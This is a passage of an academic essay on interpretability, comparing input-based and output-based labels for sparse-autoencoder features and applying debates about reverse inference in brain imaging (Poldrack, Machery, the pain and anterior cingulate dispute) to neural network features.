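In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Fuzzing tested labels written from activating text, while the intervention score tested labels written from the effects of steering. The result therefore means that features whose inputs are hard to describe often have effects that are easier to describe. One such feature made the model write words to do with reputation, but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. The study calls it an output feature, defined as one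 that causes an easily described property of the output. Arad and colleagues cite the result as evidence that labels based on activations correlate negatively with the features' causal role, but the experiment does not quite show that, because the intervention score was not applied to those labels.

There is reason to expect more of these in better models. A feature that promotes words about reputation is active wherever the model predicts such words. A label for those places would have to summarise all the computation behind that prediction, while the feature's effect could stay as simple as in a weaker model.

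### Labels written from outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of labels. In each case they gave a language model some evidence about a feature and asked it to write the label:

- MaxAct uses the texts that most activate the feature.
- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for words, and lists the 50 words that score highest and the 50 that score lowest.
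- TokenChange strengthens the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, and lists the words whose scores change most.

Only TokenChange intervenes on the running model. VocabProj is calculated from the weights, as if the feature's direction reached the output unchanged. This is less realistic for early layers, where VocabProj's labels also did worse.

The researchers tested every label on inputs and on outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For outputs, they steered the feature and two randomly chosen others while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge model was given the label and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that came from the labelled feature, which random guessing would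 get right a third of the time.

On autoencoder features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, MaxAct labels passed the output test 49.2% of the time, VocabProj labels 56.5% and TokenChange labels 54.9%. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about 24% of the MaxAct labels and 35% of the VocabProj labels. So labels written from activating text contain a little information about effects, and labels written from outputs contain only moderately more. The best combinations of methods reached about 66%, or 49% after the same correction for guessing. Pass rates were lower for features of feed-forward blocks, where the best methods passed between 45% and 50% of the time.

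Evidence about outputs also made the labels better at describing inputs. Adding VocabProj's word lists to the top examples raised the pass rate on the input test from 56.6% to 66.9%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then read the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 features, considering only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
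| They describe different aspects that combine into one meaning | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

In another example from the paper, a feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who read only the top examples would call it a business feature and might be surprised by the result of steering it.

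A feature's effects on the output can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as dead because no text in its dataset had activated them. They wrote prompts based on the features' output labels and the words the features promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in feed-forward blocks. Most of the successful prompts were only a beginning-of-text marker and one word, so it is unclear whether these features ever activate on ordinary writing.

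### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave every feature a score for each side. Both scores start from the 20 words that the feature's direction points to most strongly, found in much the same way as in VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that are on this list. The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the listed words more likely. The researchers steer the feature while the model continues "In my experience,", take the listed word that then ranks highest, and calculate

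output score = (1 − r ÷ V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

where r is the word's rank among all V words in the vocabulary and p is its probability.

They scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both. For example, a feature in layer 8 that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering it had no visible effect until the steering was strong enough to make the model write "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it made the model write about a girl in a crowd with "her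 hair a mess".

This is good evidence that a feature's trigger and its effect often differ, but a label might still be able to describe what activates the hair feature. Its input score is zero because the words that activate it are not words for hair, but they might all be words that commonly come just before "hair". Similarly, a low output score means only that the feature does not promote the words on its own list after one particular prompt. A feature in an early layer may still have a large effect through later layers. The few features with high input and output scores show how trigger and effect can be related without being the same. For example, one feature whose listed words were mostly forms of "contact" made the model write "lenses".

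The distinction is useful for steering. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark that scores whether steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. AxBench specifies a feature for each concept, and they dropped every feature with an output score below 0.1.

| Method, on Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
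| All features, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a twofold to threefold gain over AxBench's published figures, but their own run scored higher than those figures even before they removed any features. Relative to that unfiltered run, selecting by output score improved steering by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The selected features also cover fewer concepts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the general point, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

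### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

High label scores alone do not show that researchers have found the working parts of a network, because a network with no working parts can score highly too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with randomised weights. Such models have learned nothing about language and cannot write a sentence. In many settings, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights, the label scores were similar to those for trained models.

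This probably happens because a random network still responds differently to different words. Its activations on "contract" resemble one another and differ from those on "soup", so an autoencoder can find a direction for "contract", and a language model can label it correctly. The feature is selective, as the label says, but the selectivity comes from the text and from the way the network takes in words, and the network does nothing useful with it. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine comparison and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature for sarcasm would be much harder to explain this way than a feature for one word.

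Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but froze part of the autoencoder at its random starting values, either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which contains the features' directions. According to Hoang and colleagues, these autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones at predicting concepts from a few features and at changing the model's behaviour through edits to features. The editing result matters here because it comes from an intervention. An edit can succeed because the network's activations contain the relevant information and the features give some way of reaching it, so its success doesn't show that training the autoencoder discovered the units in which the network computes.

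Some causal tests distinguish learned features from random ones. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the features of a trained autoencoder had clearly different intervention scores from those of a randomly initialised one, and the right labels scored better than randomly assigned ones.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a high score on activations shows that a description predicts when the feature is active on new text, but doesn't confirm the feature's causal role. If random networks score just as well, a high average score is no evidence that a network has learned anything. The individual labels may still be accurate, and the features may be good indicators of what is in the text.

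### Steering a blank image

Some newer methods generate the label by intervening on the network. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues did this in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) for models that combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, with a language model that can discuss it. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one feature's direction at every position in a middle layer, and asked the language model to describe the image. Because the image was blank, the description had to come mostly from the feature.

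They compared three kinds of label: one from steering the feature while the model processed the blank image, one from the five images that most activated the feature, and one from steering the feature while the model processed those five images. They tested each label by generating images from it and measuring the feature's activation on them. The ranking score is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so chance is 0.5. The results for top-image labels are from the version that highlights the active regions.

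| Label written from | Gemma 3: ranking | Gemma 3: mean activation | InternVL3: ranking | InternVL3: mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.655 | 0.141 |
| Top five images | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.775 | 0.183 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.833 | 0.252 |

Labels from steering alone did worse than labels from top images, but combining the two methods did better than either, with mean activations 38% to 39% higher than with top images alone. Labels from top images were more accurate on most measures when they agreed with labels from steering, so agreement is a useful check.

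All of the study's measures concern the images that activate a feature. They show that an intervention can improve a description of inputs, but not whether the labels predict any effect beyond the language model's answer. Steering alone still did better than guessing, and much better than random directions of the same length. The language model had seen no image containing the concept, so the feature's effect must have had something in common with what activates it.

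Steering also avoided some mistakes about context. One feature's label from top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering the same feature gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features on which the two methods differed most, and counted how often the steering label described a background while the top-image label described an animal. For Gemma 3 this happened with 125 features, or 41.7% (the paper prints 47.7%, which does not fit the count). When they covered the inactive parts of the top images, the number fell to 23. Covering those parts could therefore prevent most of these mistakes without any intervention on the network.

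### Labels from weights and circuits

*Circuit Insights* takes its evidence from the connections between features. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a whole feed-forward block does to its input. This makes it possible to calculate how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

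The part in brackets depends only on the weights. The first method, WeightLens, uses it to find the words and earlier features with unusually strong connections to a feature. It then discards any words that don't activate the feature when they are the model's only input. It needs no dataset, and no language model to write the label. The second method, CircuitLens, starts from texts that activate the feature, traces which earlier words contributed to the activation through the attention heads, and hides the other words. It also traces which words in the model's continuation the feature helped produce.

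CircuitLens can find a role that a feature's top examples don't show. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2 2B is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, which suggests an unremarkable label, but its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

The study scores labels on several measures. Clarity is high if text written from the label activates the feature strongly, purity is high if little else activates it, and faithfulness is high if changing the feature changes how much the labelled concept appears in the output. The table shows scores averaged over the ten layers tested and compares each method with labels from top examples.

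| Labels | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Top examples, in the same comparison | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| CircuitLens, inputs and outputs | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Top examples, in the same comparison | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

Both methods made labels clearer. WeightLens labels were less pure, because a list of words misses whatever depends on context, and the method produced a usable label for only 32.7% of the features in this model. Neither method improved faithfulness, which was close to zero for every kind of label. The researchers attribute this to the transcoders. Each feature adds only a little to the residual stream and other features can compensate for it, so changing one rarely has a visible effect. If so, faithfulness is a poor measure of label quality here, since no description of a feature's effect can score well when the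 effect is too small to see. The researchers suggest changing groups of features or whole circuits instead.

Knowing the weights does not replace such a test. A strong connection predicts that one feature will influence another if nothing in between interferes. WeightLens checks that prediction for the words that activate a feature, but not for the words it promotes.

### Labels that describe only inputs

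A defender of automated labels could reply that a label such as "legal terms" is meant to describe the text on which a feature is active, not the feature's effects. For many purposes that is enough. Someone who wants to find all the contracts in a collection, or to be warned when a conversation turns to explosives, needs a feature that reliably indicates that content, regardless of what intervening on it does.

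This is a reasonable defence of the labels, but it has two weaknesses. First, the sign has to be reliable, and even GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8 fitted, on average, only half of the text that activated their neurons. Second, people use the labels for steering, which depends on what features do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that this is a common use of feature descriptions, and Arad and colleagues note that people usually choose features to steer by the text that activates them. A bare noun phrase encourages this, because "the legal feature" sounds like a component with a particular function. Even a label that someone has checked by steering may hold only at the strength they tried, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found with the disclaimer feature.

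The wording of labels can itself be a problem. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and ask whether it includes question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", which makes a label hard to refute. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

A less drastic remedy would be to write input labels as complete sentences that include their evidence. For the legal feature, with invented figures, a label might read:

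> This feature activates on defined terms in English contracts, such as "the Licensee". In a sample of web text, 80% of the passages that activated it contained such a term, and 45% of the passages containing such a term activated it. Its effect on output has not been tested.

"Active on" is better than "represents", "encodes" or "detects", because those words suggest that the network uses the information. Someone building a monitor needs both percentages, the first to estimate how many alarms would be false and the second to estimate how many contracts the monitor would miss. The sample should include weak activations as well as strong ones, and the label should name the source of the text. For a feature from a new autoencoder, it would also help to give the average score that the same procedure achieves on a randomised network.

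When someone tests a feature's effect, the result should go in its own sentence, with the method and strength of the intervention. The feature from layer 21 would then be described in one sentence as active on "on" and certain verbs, and in another as contributing to "the basis of". A reader choosing features to steer would use the second sentence and, if it was missing, would know not to rely on the first.

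## Is comparing likelihoods still a good defence?

Poldrack's formula needs a prior, but nobody knows what it should be for most mental processes, or how often an unfamiliar stream of conversations will turn to law. In 2014 the philosopher Edouard Machery defended reverse inference by comparing likelihoods, which doesn't require a prior. Calzavarini and Cevolani place this among several proposals for improving reverse inference. Other researchers kept the prior and narrowed the question to a single task. Both ideas apply to neural networks, and Machery's also covers data that brain imagers rarely had, such as the result of an ablation.

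### One hypothesis against a named rival

Machery's defence rests on a rule known as the law of likelihood. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. According to the law, activity favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if H₁ made the activity more probable, and the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(ACT | H₁) ÷ P(ACT | H₂)

This resembles the Bayes factor in Poldrack's analysis but has a different denominator. Poldrack divides by how often the region becomes active when the process is absent, whatever else is going on, while Machery divides by how often it becomes active under one named alternative. Machery calls the activity diagnostic if the ratio is high, so activity can be diagnostic even if it isn't selective for the process.

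For example, *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* reviews evidence that processing the sounds of words and processing their meanings go with different patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active in 60% of tasks that require meaning, 15% of tasks that require only sound, and 60% of all other tasks. Its activity is then very poor evidence of meaning in general. But if we only want to know whether people did a certain word task by sound or by meaning, we can ignore the other tasks, and activity favours meaning by 4 to 1.

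One objection Machery considered is that neuroscientists are not interested in comparative conclusions. They want to know which process occurred, and they cannot learn this from a ratio of 4, since both hypotheses may be improbable. A likelihoodist can reply that many experiments are designed to decide between two theories, and for those the experimenter needs a comparison. A related worry is that readers will mistake "favours meaning over sound" for "shows meaning".

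Another objection is that a negative hypothesis, such as "no language processing is occurring", does not predict any particular rate of activity, because the rate depends on what is occurring instead. A likelihoodist has to replace it with something more specific. Machery also discussed whether researchers would do better with a Bayesian version, which uses the same likelihoods and adds a prior. The case against adding a prior is that it arguably has no objective justification in typical cases. *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* gives this complaint about Bayesian methods in explaining why some methodologists look for a third approach.

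*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) raises a more serious problem. The law doesn't require researchers to name the rival hypothesis before seeing the data, so they can search for one that fits better. Suppose ten contracts all activate a feature. The hypothesis "active on 80% of contracts" gives that result a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The hypothesis "active on exactly these ten contracts" gives it a probability of 1, so the law favours this absurd hypothesis by more than 9 to 1. The statistician Richard Royall, a leading likelihoodist, would answer that the data do favour it, and that we are reluctant to accept it because of our prior beliefs. That answer is consistent, but it brings back the priors that the method was supposed to avoid.

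In a neural network, an easier remedy is to test the tailored hypothesis on new data. It predicts that an eleventh contract will not activate the feature, and running one through the network takes less than a second, whereas brain imagers had to scan more people to get new data.

### Support and probability

Suppose a feature is active on 80% of legal texts and 5% of other texts. The ratio is 16, which counts as strong evidence by Jeffreys's convention. Suppose also that 2% of all texts are legal. Then in a sample of 10,000 texts,

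- 200 are legal, and 160 of these activate the feature;
- 9,800 are not legal, and 490 of these activate it.

Of the 650 texts that activate the feature, 160 are legal, so the posterior is about 25%. Someone who concluded from the activation that a text was legal would be wrong about three times out of four, even though the evidence was strong.

Cevolani and Coraci, in *Reverse inference, Bayesian confirmation, and the neuroscience of moral reasoning*, distinguish how probable a hypothesis is from how much the evidence confirms it. Activity confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and the Bayes factor measures how strongly. A hypothesis can be confirmed but still improbable, as in the previous example, or probable without being confirmed. For instance, if 90% of the texts in a law firm's archive are legal, an observation with a Bayes factor of ½ lowers the probability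 that a text is legal only to 82%.

Brain imagers often hid this difference by setting every prior to 0.5. With such a flat prior, the prior odds are 1 and

posterior = Bayes factor ÷ (1 + Bayes factor)

For the legal feature this gives 16 ÷ 17, or 94%. This figure is only the Bayes factor rewritten on a scale from 0 to 1, though it looks like the probability that a text is legal. *L'analisi bayesiana dell'inferenza inversa in neuroscienza* (Coraci and Cevolani, 2022) considers Poldrack's Bayesian approach sound but criticises the widely used flat priors. It argues that they blur probability with confirmation, make the Bayesian analysis likelihoodist, and risk confusing forward with reverse inference. The formula shows why, because its right-hand side contains only rates of activity given that a process is present or absent, and forward inference supplies those rates.

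The criticism is more of the presentation than of Machery. A likelihoodist who reports "16 to 1 in favour of legal text" has not claimed that the text is probably legal, but someone who reports 94% has, or will seem to have.

The ratio of 16 also depends on what the other texts are. Suppose that 400 of the 9,800 are insurance brochures, and that the feature is active on 320 of these and on 170 of the remaining 9,400. Activity then doesn't favour "contract or court ruling" over "insurance brochure" at all, but favours it over everything else by 44 to 1. The overall ratio of 16 doesn't show this difference. A network researcher can at least calculate the overall ratio, because "other text" refers to a definite dataset, so the difficulty over negative hypotheses is reduced to specifying that dataset.

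### Pain and the anterior cingulate

The largest test of likelihoods in brain imaging was the dispute over whether the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain. The dispute drew on NeuroSynth, a database of the brain coordinates that papers report and the words they use often. NeuroSynth treats frequent use of a word such as "pain" as a sign that the study involved pain, then estimates how often studies with and without the word report activity at a location.

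Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used 10,903 studies to examine 21 terms related to pain, executive control, conflict and salience. With forward inference, all of the terms were associated with some activity in the region, but with reverse inference, only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" were associated with activity across much of it. They then compared one term from each group at eight points along the region's midline. Pain reached their threshold for significance at seven points, conflict at one, and executive control and salience at none.

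They ran these comparisons on Z-scores. A Z-score shows how surprising the association between a word and activity would be if the two were unrelated. It grows with the number of studies as well as with the size of the association. In an invented example, a region is active in 10% of studies generally, and a researcher looks at two terms:

| Term | Studies using it | Share with activity | Ratio to the general rate | Z-score |
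|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 30% | 3 | 6.7 |
| Y | 900 | 20% | 2 | 10.0 |

Here Z = (share − 0.10) ÷ √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ number of studies). Y has the higher Z-score, but activity is better evidence of X. Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, objected that a large Z-score shows only that some association exists, not whether the probability of pain given activity is nearer 95% or 25%.

Lieberman and Eisenberger chose their measure because posteriors from small samples are more likely to be inflated, and they wrote that their graphs looked much the same with either measure. Pain also had fewer studies than executive control (410 against 531). So the mistake probably did not affect the order of the four terms, but it did affect what they thought they could conclude from it.

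Yarkoni's second objection was that the main comparison left out fear, reward and the control of bodily functions such as heart rate, which also show robust effects in the region. Lieberman and Eisenberger did search the whole database for the top term at each of eight points, and "pain" came first at six, but they again ranked the terms by Z-score. In their reply to Yarkoni, they said they had meant "selective" in the weak sense that pain is a more reliable source of activity in the region than the other terms of interest, not in the strong sense that only pain activates it. Yarkoni answered that anyone could then publish a paper called "The dACC is selective for fear" by leaving pain out of the terms of interest.

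They also argued that fear and bodily control didn't need to be tested as competitors to pain, because all three belong to the same family of distress-related explanations. Yarkoni replied that their title named pain and not the family, and that other researchers regard these as separate functions. He proposed a stricter use of "selective", under which a region must have a robust association with the function and a negligible one with all readily available alternatives, and researchers must make sure those alternatives include the main candidates from the literature. This is close to Poldrack's selectivity, which Machery had hoped to avoid. Under the law of likelihood, showing that the evidence favours pain over executive control, conflict and salience doesn't show whether it favours pain over fear.

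The third problem was that terms have very different base rates. "Pain" occurs in about 3.5% of NeuroSynth's studies, "memory" in 16% and "motor" in 18%. The website used a prior of 0.5 for every term, which gave "pain" a posterior of 70% to 90% in places. When Yarkoni used the actual frequencies, the posterior for "pain" peaked at 15% to 20%, in the posterior insula, and was no higher than 10% in most of the cingulate region. "Motor" had a higher posterior than "pain" throughout the cingulate region, although its Z-scores there were mostly lower.

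We should expect that reversal when comparing a rare hypothesis with a common one. With the real base rates, if activity multiplies the odds of pain by 3 and the odds of movement by 1.2, the posterior is about 10% for pain and 21% for movement. Yet activity is 2.4 times as probable in a pain study as in a movement study. Movement is therefore the better bet for the study's topic, even though the scan supports pain over movement.

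Yarkoni did not trust the actual frequencies in the database either, because they reflect what scientists like to study. Pain could be ten times as common in life as in the database. He concluded, "No priors, no reverse inference." Machery would dispute that, since comparing two hypotheses needs no prior. But Yarkoni was right about the claim he was attacking, that activity in the region indicates pain, because it is a claim about probability and so needs a prior.

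In *Pain in the ACC?*, a 2016 letter, Wager, Atlas and colleagues checked the database by hand. They read the titles and abstracts of 240 of the 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of a point that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain. Of those 240, 12% were about pain and half were about cognition. A later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, compares the 12% with the shares for attention (19%), emotion (12%), memory (12%) and language (8%), and infers that the response is largely unselective for pain.

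Activity near this point is stronger evidence for pain than the low posterior of 12% suggests, because pain's prior probability was also low. If 3.5% of all studies concern pain, the activity multiplies the odds of pain by about 3.8, compared with 2.3 for language and Broca's area. This comparison is rough, since the 3.5% comes from counting words and the 12% from reading abstracts. Calzavarini and Cevolani note that Yarkoni judged reverse inferences by their posteriors, while Poldrack had also used the Bayes factor, and that neuroscientists had hardly discussed which measure to use. The two consider Yarkoni's general pessimism about reverse inference unwarranted.

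Lieberman and Eisenberger's data seem to support the claim that activity at most of these points favours pain over executive control, conflict and salience. Calling the region "selective for pain" is a stronger claim, and calling pain the "best psychological description" of its function is stronger still. Wager and colleagues doubted that any one- or two-word description could fit a region with some 550 million neurons, only a small minority of which are related to pain.

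Researchers who study networks can avoid two of these problems. They can measure how often a feature is active on as many texts as they like, so sample size need not distort the comparison, and they can count how common each kind of text is. But they still have to choose which alternatives to compare, as researchers did for the cingulate. A feature may be labelled "legal terms" because it is active more often on legal texts than on recipes, poems and sports reports, even though it was never tested on insurance brochures.

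### Reverse inference within one task

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, defended a different restriction. Instead of naming a rival process, the researcher fixes the task T and makes every probability in Poldrack's formula conditional on it:

posterior odds given T = prior odds given T × [P(ACT | COG, T) ÷ P(ACT | not COG, T)]

A region that is active in many different tasks can still be informative within one of them. Suppose a region is active in 80% of the cases where people process meaning and in 40% of all other cases, a likelihood ratio of 2. Among reading tasks alone, it might be active in 80% of the cases where people process meaning and in 10% of the others, a ratio of 8. The ratio is higher because looking only at reading tasks excludes most of the other things that activate the region.

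In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) did not dispute this analysis. He noted that he had mentioned the possibility in 2006, and that he and Anthony Wagner had made a similar point about the left prefrontal cortex in 2004. He also rejected the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had begun to appear in peer reviews, because he had always thought the reasoning useful for discovery. But he objected that Hutzler's case is unusual, because researchers seldom have earlier data from very similar tasks and almost always use reverse inference "where one doesn't know what to expect".

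A narrow set of prompts might seem to give network researchers the known task that imagers lacked. In the GPT-2 experiments with Mary and John, every prompt followed one pattern and had one right answer. A researcher using such prompts can set the prior by choosing how often each name comes first, and can measure each component's activity under both orders instead of borrowing rates from another laboratory's experiment on other people. If a component is active on 95% of prompts with one order and 2% with the other, its activity is strong evidence of the order.

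The researcher knows what the prompts contain and which answer is right, but the network might reach that answer in several ways. A likelihood ratio for "Mary comes first" against "John comes first" compares two hypotheses about the content of the prompt. To support a claim about the process, the ratio has to compare two ways of producing the answer, and the researcher has to know how often the component would be active under each.

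The ratio may also change when the prompts change. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of contracts, 80% of insurance brochures and 1% of recipes. In a dataset that is half contracts and half recipes, 99% of the prompts that activate the feature are contracts. If brochures replace half of the recipes, the figure falls to 66%. Neuron 221 in BERT is a real example, because "questions about the meaning of songs" described its top sentences only on Quora.

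Researchers can therefore answer Poldrack's objection for experiments on a narrow prompt distribution. A narrow distribution doesn't solve the problem for most automated labels, which people generate from broad text and then apply to new text of any kind. It also helps little with safety monitors, which are meant to warn users about conversations nobody anticipated. Network researchers can measure the rates again on each new kind of text, which imagers could not do, but only if they know the text is new.

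Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, fix the task and name the rival hypotheses. They argue that imaging seldom confirms or refines a psychological generalisation but can help researchers choose between two mechanisms that would explain it. Their main example is a pair of moral dilemmas. Most people say they would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. One theory is that an abstract rule against using people as means blocks the calculation of lives saved, and the other is that a negative emotion, such as distress, blocks it.

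Connecting these theories with a scan requires what Del Pinal and Nathan call bridge laws, which link psychological processes to patterns of activity. In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people while they considered such dilemmas. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with negative emotion, and dilemmas like the switch produced more in regions associated with working memory and cognitive control. Del Pinal and Nathan argue that this favours the emotion theory, because the rule theory predicts the same kind of rule-based reasoning for both kinds of dilemma.

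The evidence from the emotional regions is weaker than it first appears. As Del Pinal and Nathan say, people could feel distress at the footbridge as a side effect even if the rule theory is true. If nearly everyone who imagines pushing a stranger to his death feels distressed, activity in those regions is likely under both theories and hardly favours either. To address whether the emotion influences the decision, they turn to studies in which something had changed the emotion and the decision changed too. People whom researchers had put in a good mood were more willing to push. So were patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and patients with a form of dementia that impairs emotion but spares abstract reasoning.

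### Used, or present but unused

The two theories of the footbridge differ over whether the emotion is part of the mechanism or merely accompanies it. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, makes the same distinction between two kinds of reverse inference. A predictive reverse inference treats neural activity as a reliable indicator of a process, as a biomarker is of a disease. A functional one treats the activity as realising or implementing the process. Weiskopf thinks many studies seem to make functional claims on evidence that supports only predictive ones.

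For the legal feature, the corresponding hypotheses are

- used: later layers rely on the feature to produce legal text;
- present but unused: the feature is active on legal text, but later layers ignore it.

Both predict activity on 80% of legal texts and 5% of others. Whatever the researcher observes, the ratio is

P(activations | used) ÷ P(activations | unused) = 1

A million more texts would leave the likelihood ratio at 1, because each text multiplies it by 1. This is because the network computes from earlier layers to later ones. When it reads a fixed text, the feature's activation depends on the input and the earlier layers, so how later layers use the activation can't change it.

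There are two exceptions. If the network is writing the text itself, a feature that promotes legal words may cause the words that activate it next. Training might also make used features activate differently from unused ones, for instance more strongly. Activations would then be some evidence of use, but to know how strong that evidence is, someone would first have to intervene on many features to find out which ones the network uses.

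An ablation can test directly whether the network uses the feature. Suppose that ablating the feature noticeably reduces legal output with probability 0.7 if the network uses it and 0.1 if it doesn't. The 0.1 allows for side effects, such as disturbing some other computation. A noticeable reduction then favours the hypothesis that the network uses the feature, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7. If there is no noticeable reduction, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 1/3.

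Now suppose that other components often compensate for the missing feature, as Rushing and Nanda found with attention heads, and that this lowers the 0.7 to 0.4. The last column shows the probability that the network uses the feature, for a researcher who started at 50%.

| Result | If used | If unused | Ratio | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, no backup | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% |
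| No effect, no backup | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 25% |
| Effect, with backup | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| No effect, with backup | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 40% |

Backup components weaken both results, especially the null one. A positive result is still moderate evidence by Jeffreys's convention, but a null result barely favours "unused". Repeating the ablation on similar texts would not add much, since the same backup would probably hide the effect each time. Finding the backup components and ablating them, first alone and then together with the feature, would be more informative. If the network uses the feature, ablating both should do more damage than ablating the backups alone.

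The result now depends on the 0.7 and the 0.1, which are invented here and would be guesses in many real studies. Researchers can estimate the 0.1 by ablating random directions of similar size and counting how often legal output falls. The 0.7 is harder to estimate because it requires a collection of features known to be in use. Toy networks like Bal's provide some, but a rate measured in a network with 8 hidden numbers may not hold for a language model.

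The way a researcher chose the component can also make a successful intervention uninformative. DAS trains a direction to change the answer, so patching it may succeed whether the network normally uses that direction or the patch activates a dormant pathway. If the probability of success is 0.95 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, however large the effect. A fair test needs a prediction that the search was not trained to satisfy.

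The same arithmetic applies to claims about causal role. If damage to contracts has a probability of 0.7 under both "raises the probability of words like 'hereinafter'" and "marks passages as formal", the ablation that favoured "used" by 7 to 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two roles. The recipe test distinguishes them better. If a recipe that turns formal without legal terms has a probability of 0.6 under the formality hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, that result favours formality by 6 to 1.

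Machery's comparison of likelihoods therefore still works for neural networks, but the data required depend on the claim. Activations alone can support an engagement claim about what kind of text is present over the rival hypotheses a researcher has thought to include. For function claims, the rival hypotheses that matter usually predict the same activations but different effects of changing the component, so only an intervention can give a likelihood ratio other than 1.

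## Does it help to read networks and patterns instead of single units?

Machery defended reverse inference by changing the comparison, but he kept Poldrack's unit, the active region. Other defenders use a whole network of regions or a detailed pattern of activity instead. A single region may take part in too many processes to indicate any one of them, while a network or pattern may take part in fewer. Regions may also be selective after all, and psychologists may have described their functions in the wrong vocabulary. Interpretability researchers have made similar changes with circuits, probes and the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

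### A more abstract vocabulary

A region on the underside of the brain, the left posterior lateral fusiform, is more active when people look at words than at checkerboards. As Klein recounts in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012), one team concluded that the region identifies the visual forms of words. Price and Friston (2005) pointed out that it is also active when people name pictures, name patches of colour or read braille, and proposed a label that fits all of these tasks, "sensorimotor integration". Under that label, activity in the region would show with certainty that sensorimotor integration was occurring.

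Klein objects that the label "sensorimotor integration" is too vague to be useful. Nearly all of the cortex integrates sensation and movement at some level of description, so it is hard to think of a psychological theory that the activity would count against. Poldrack's formula supports this objection. With the new label, P(ACT | not COG) falls to zero and the posterior rises to 1. But if 95% of tasks involve sensorimotor integration, the prior was already 0.95, so the activity raises the probability by only 0.05.

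Klein compares the label to a description of the pistons in a diesel truck. The pistons usually drive the wheels, but when the driver turns on the engine brake, they slow the truck down. We could cover both cases by saying that the pistons speed the truck up, slow it down or keep it at a steady speed, but that is true of everything under the bonnet.

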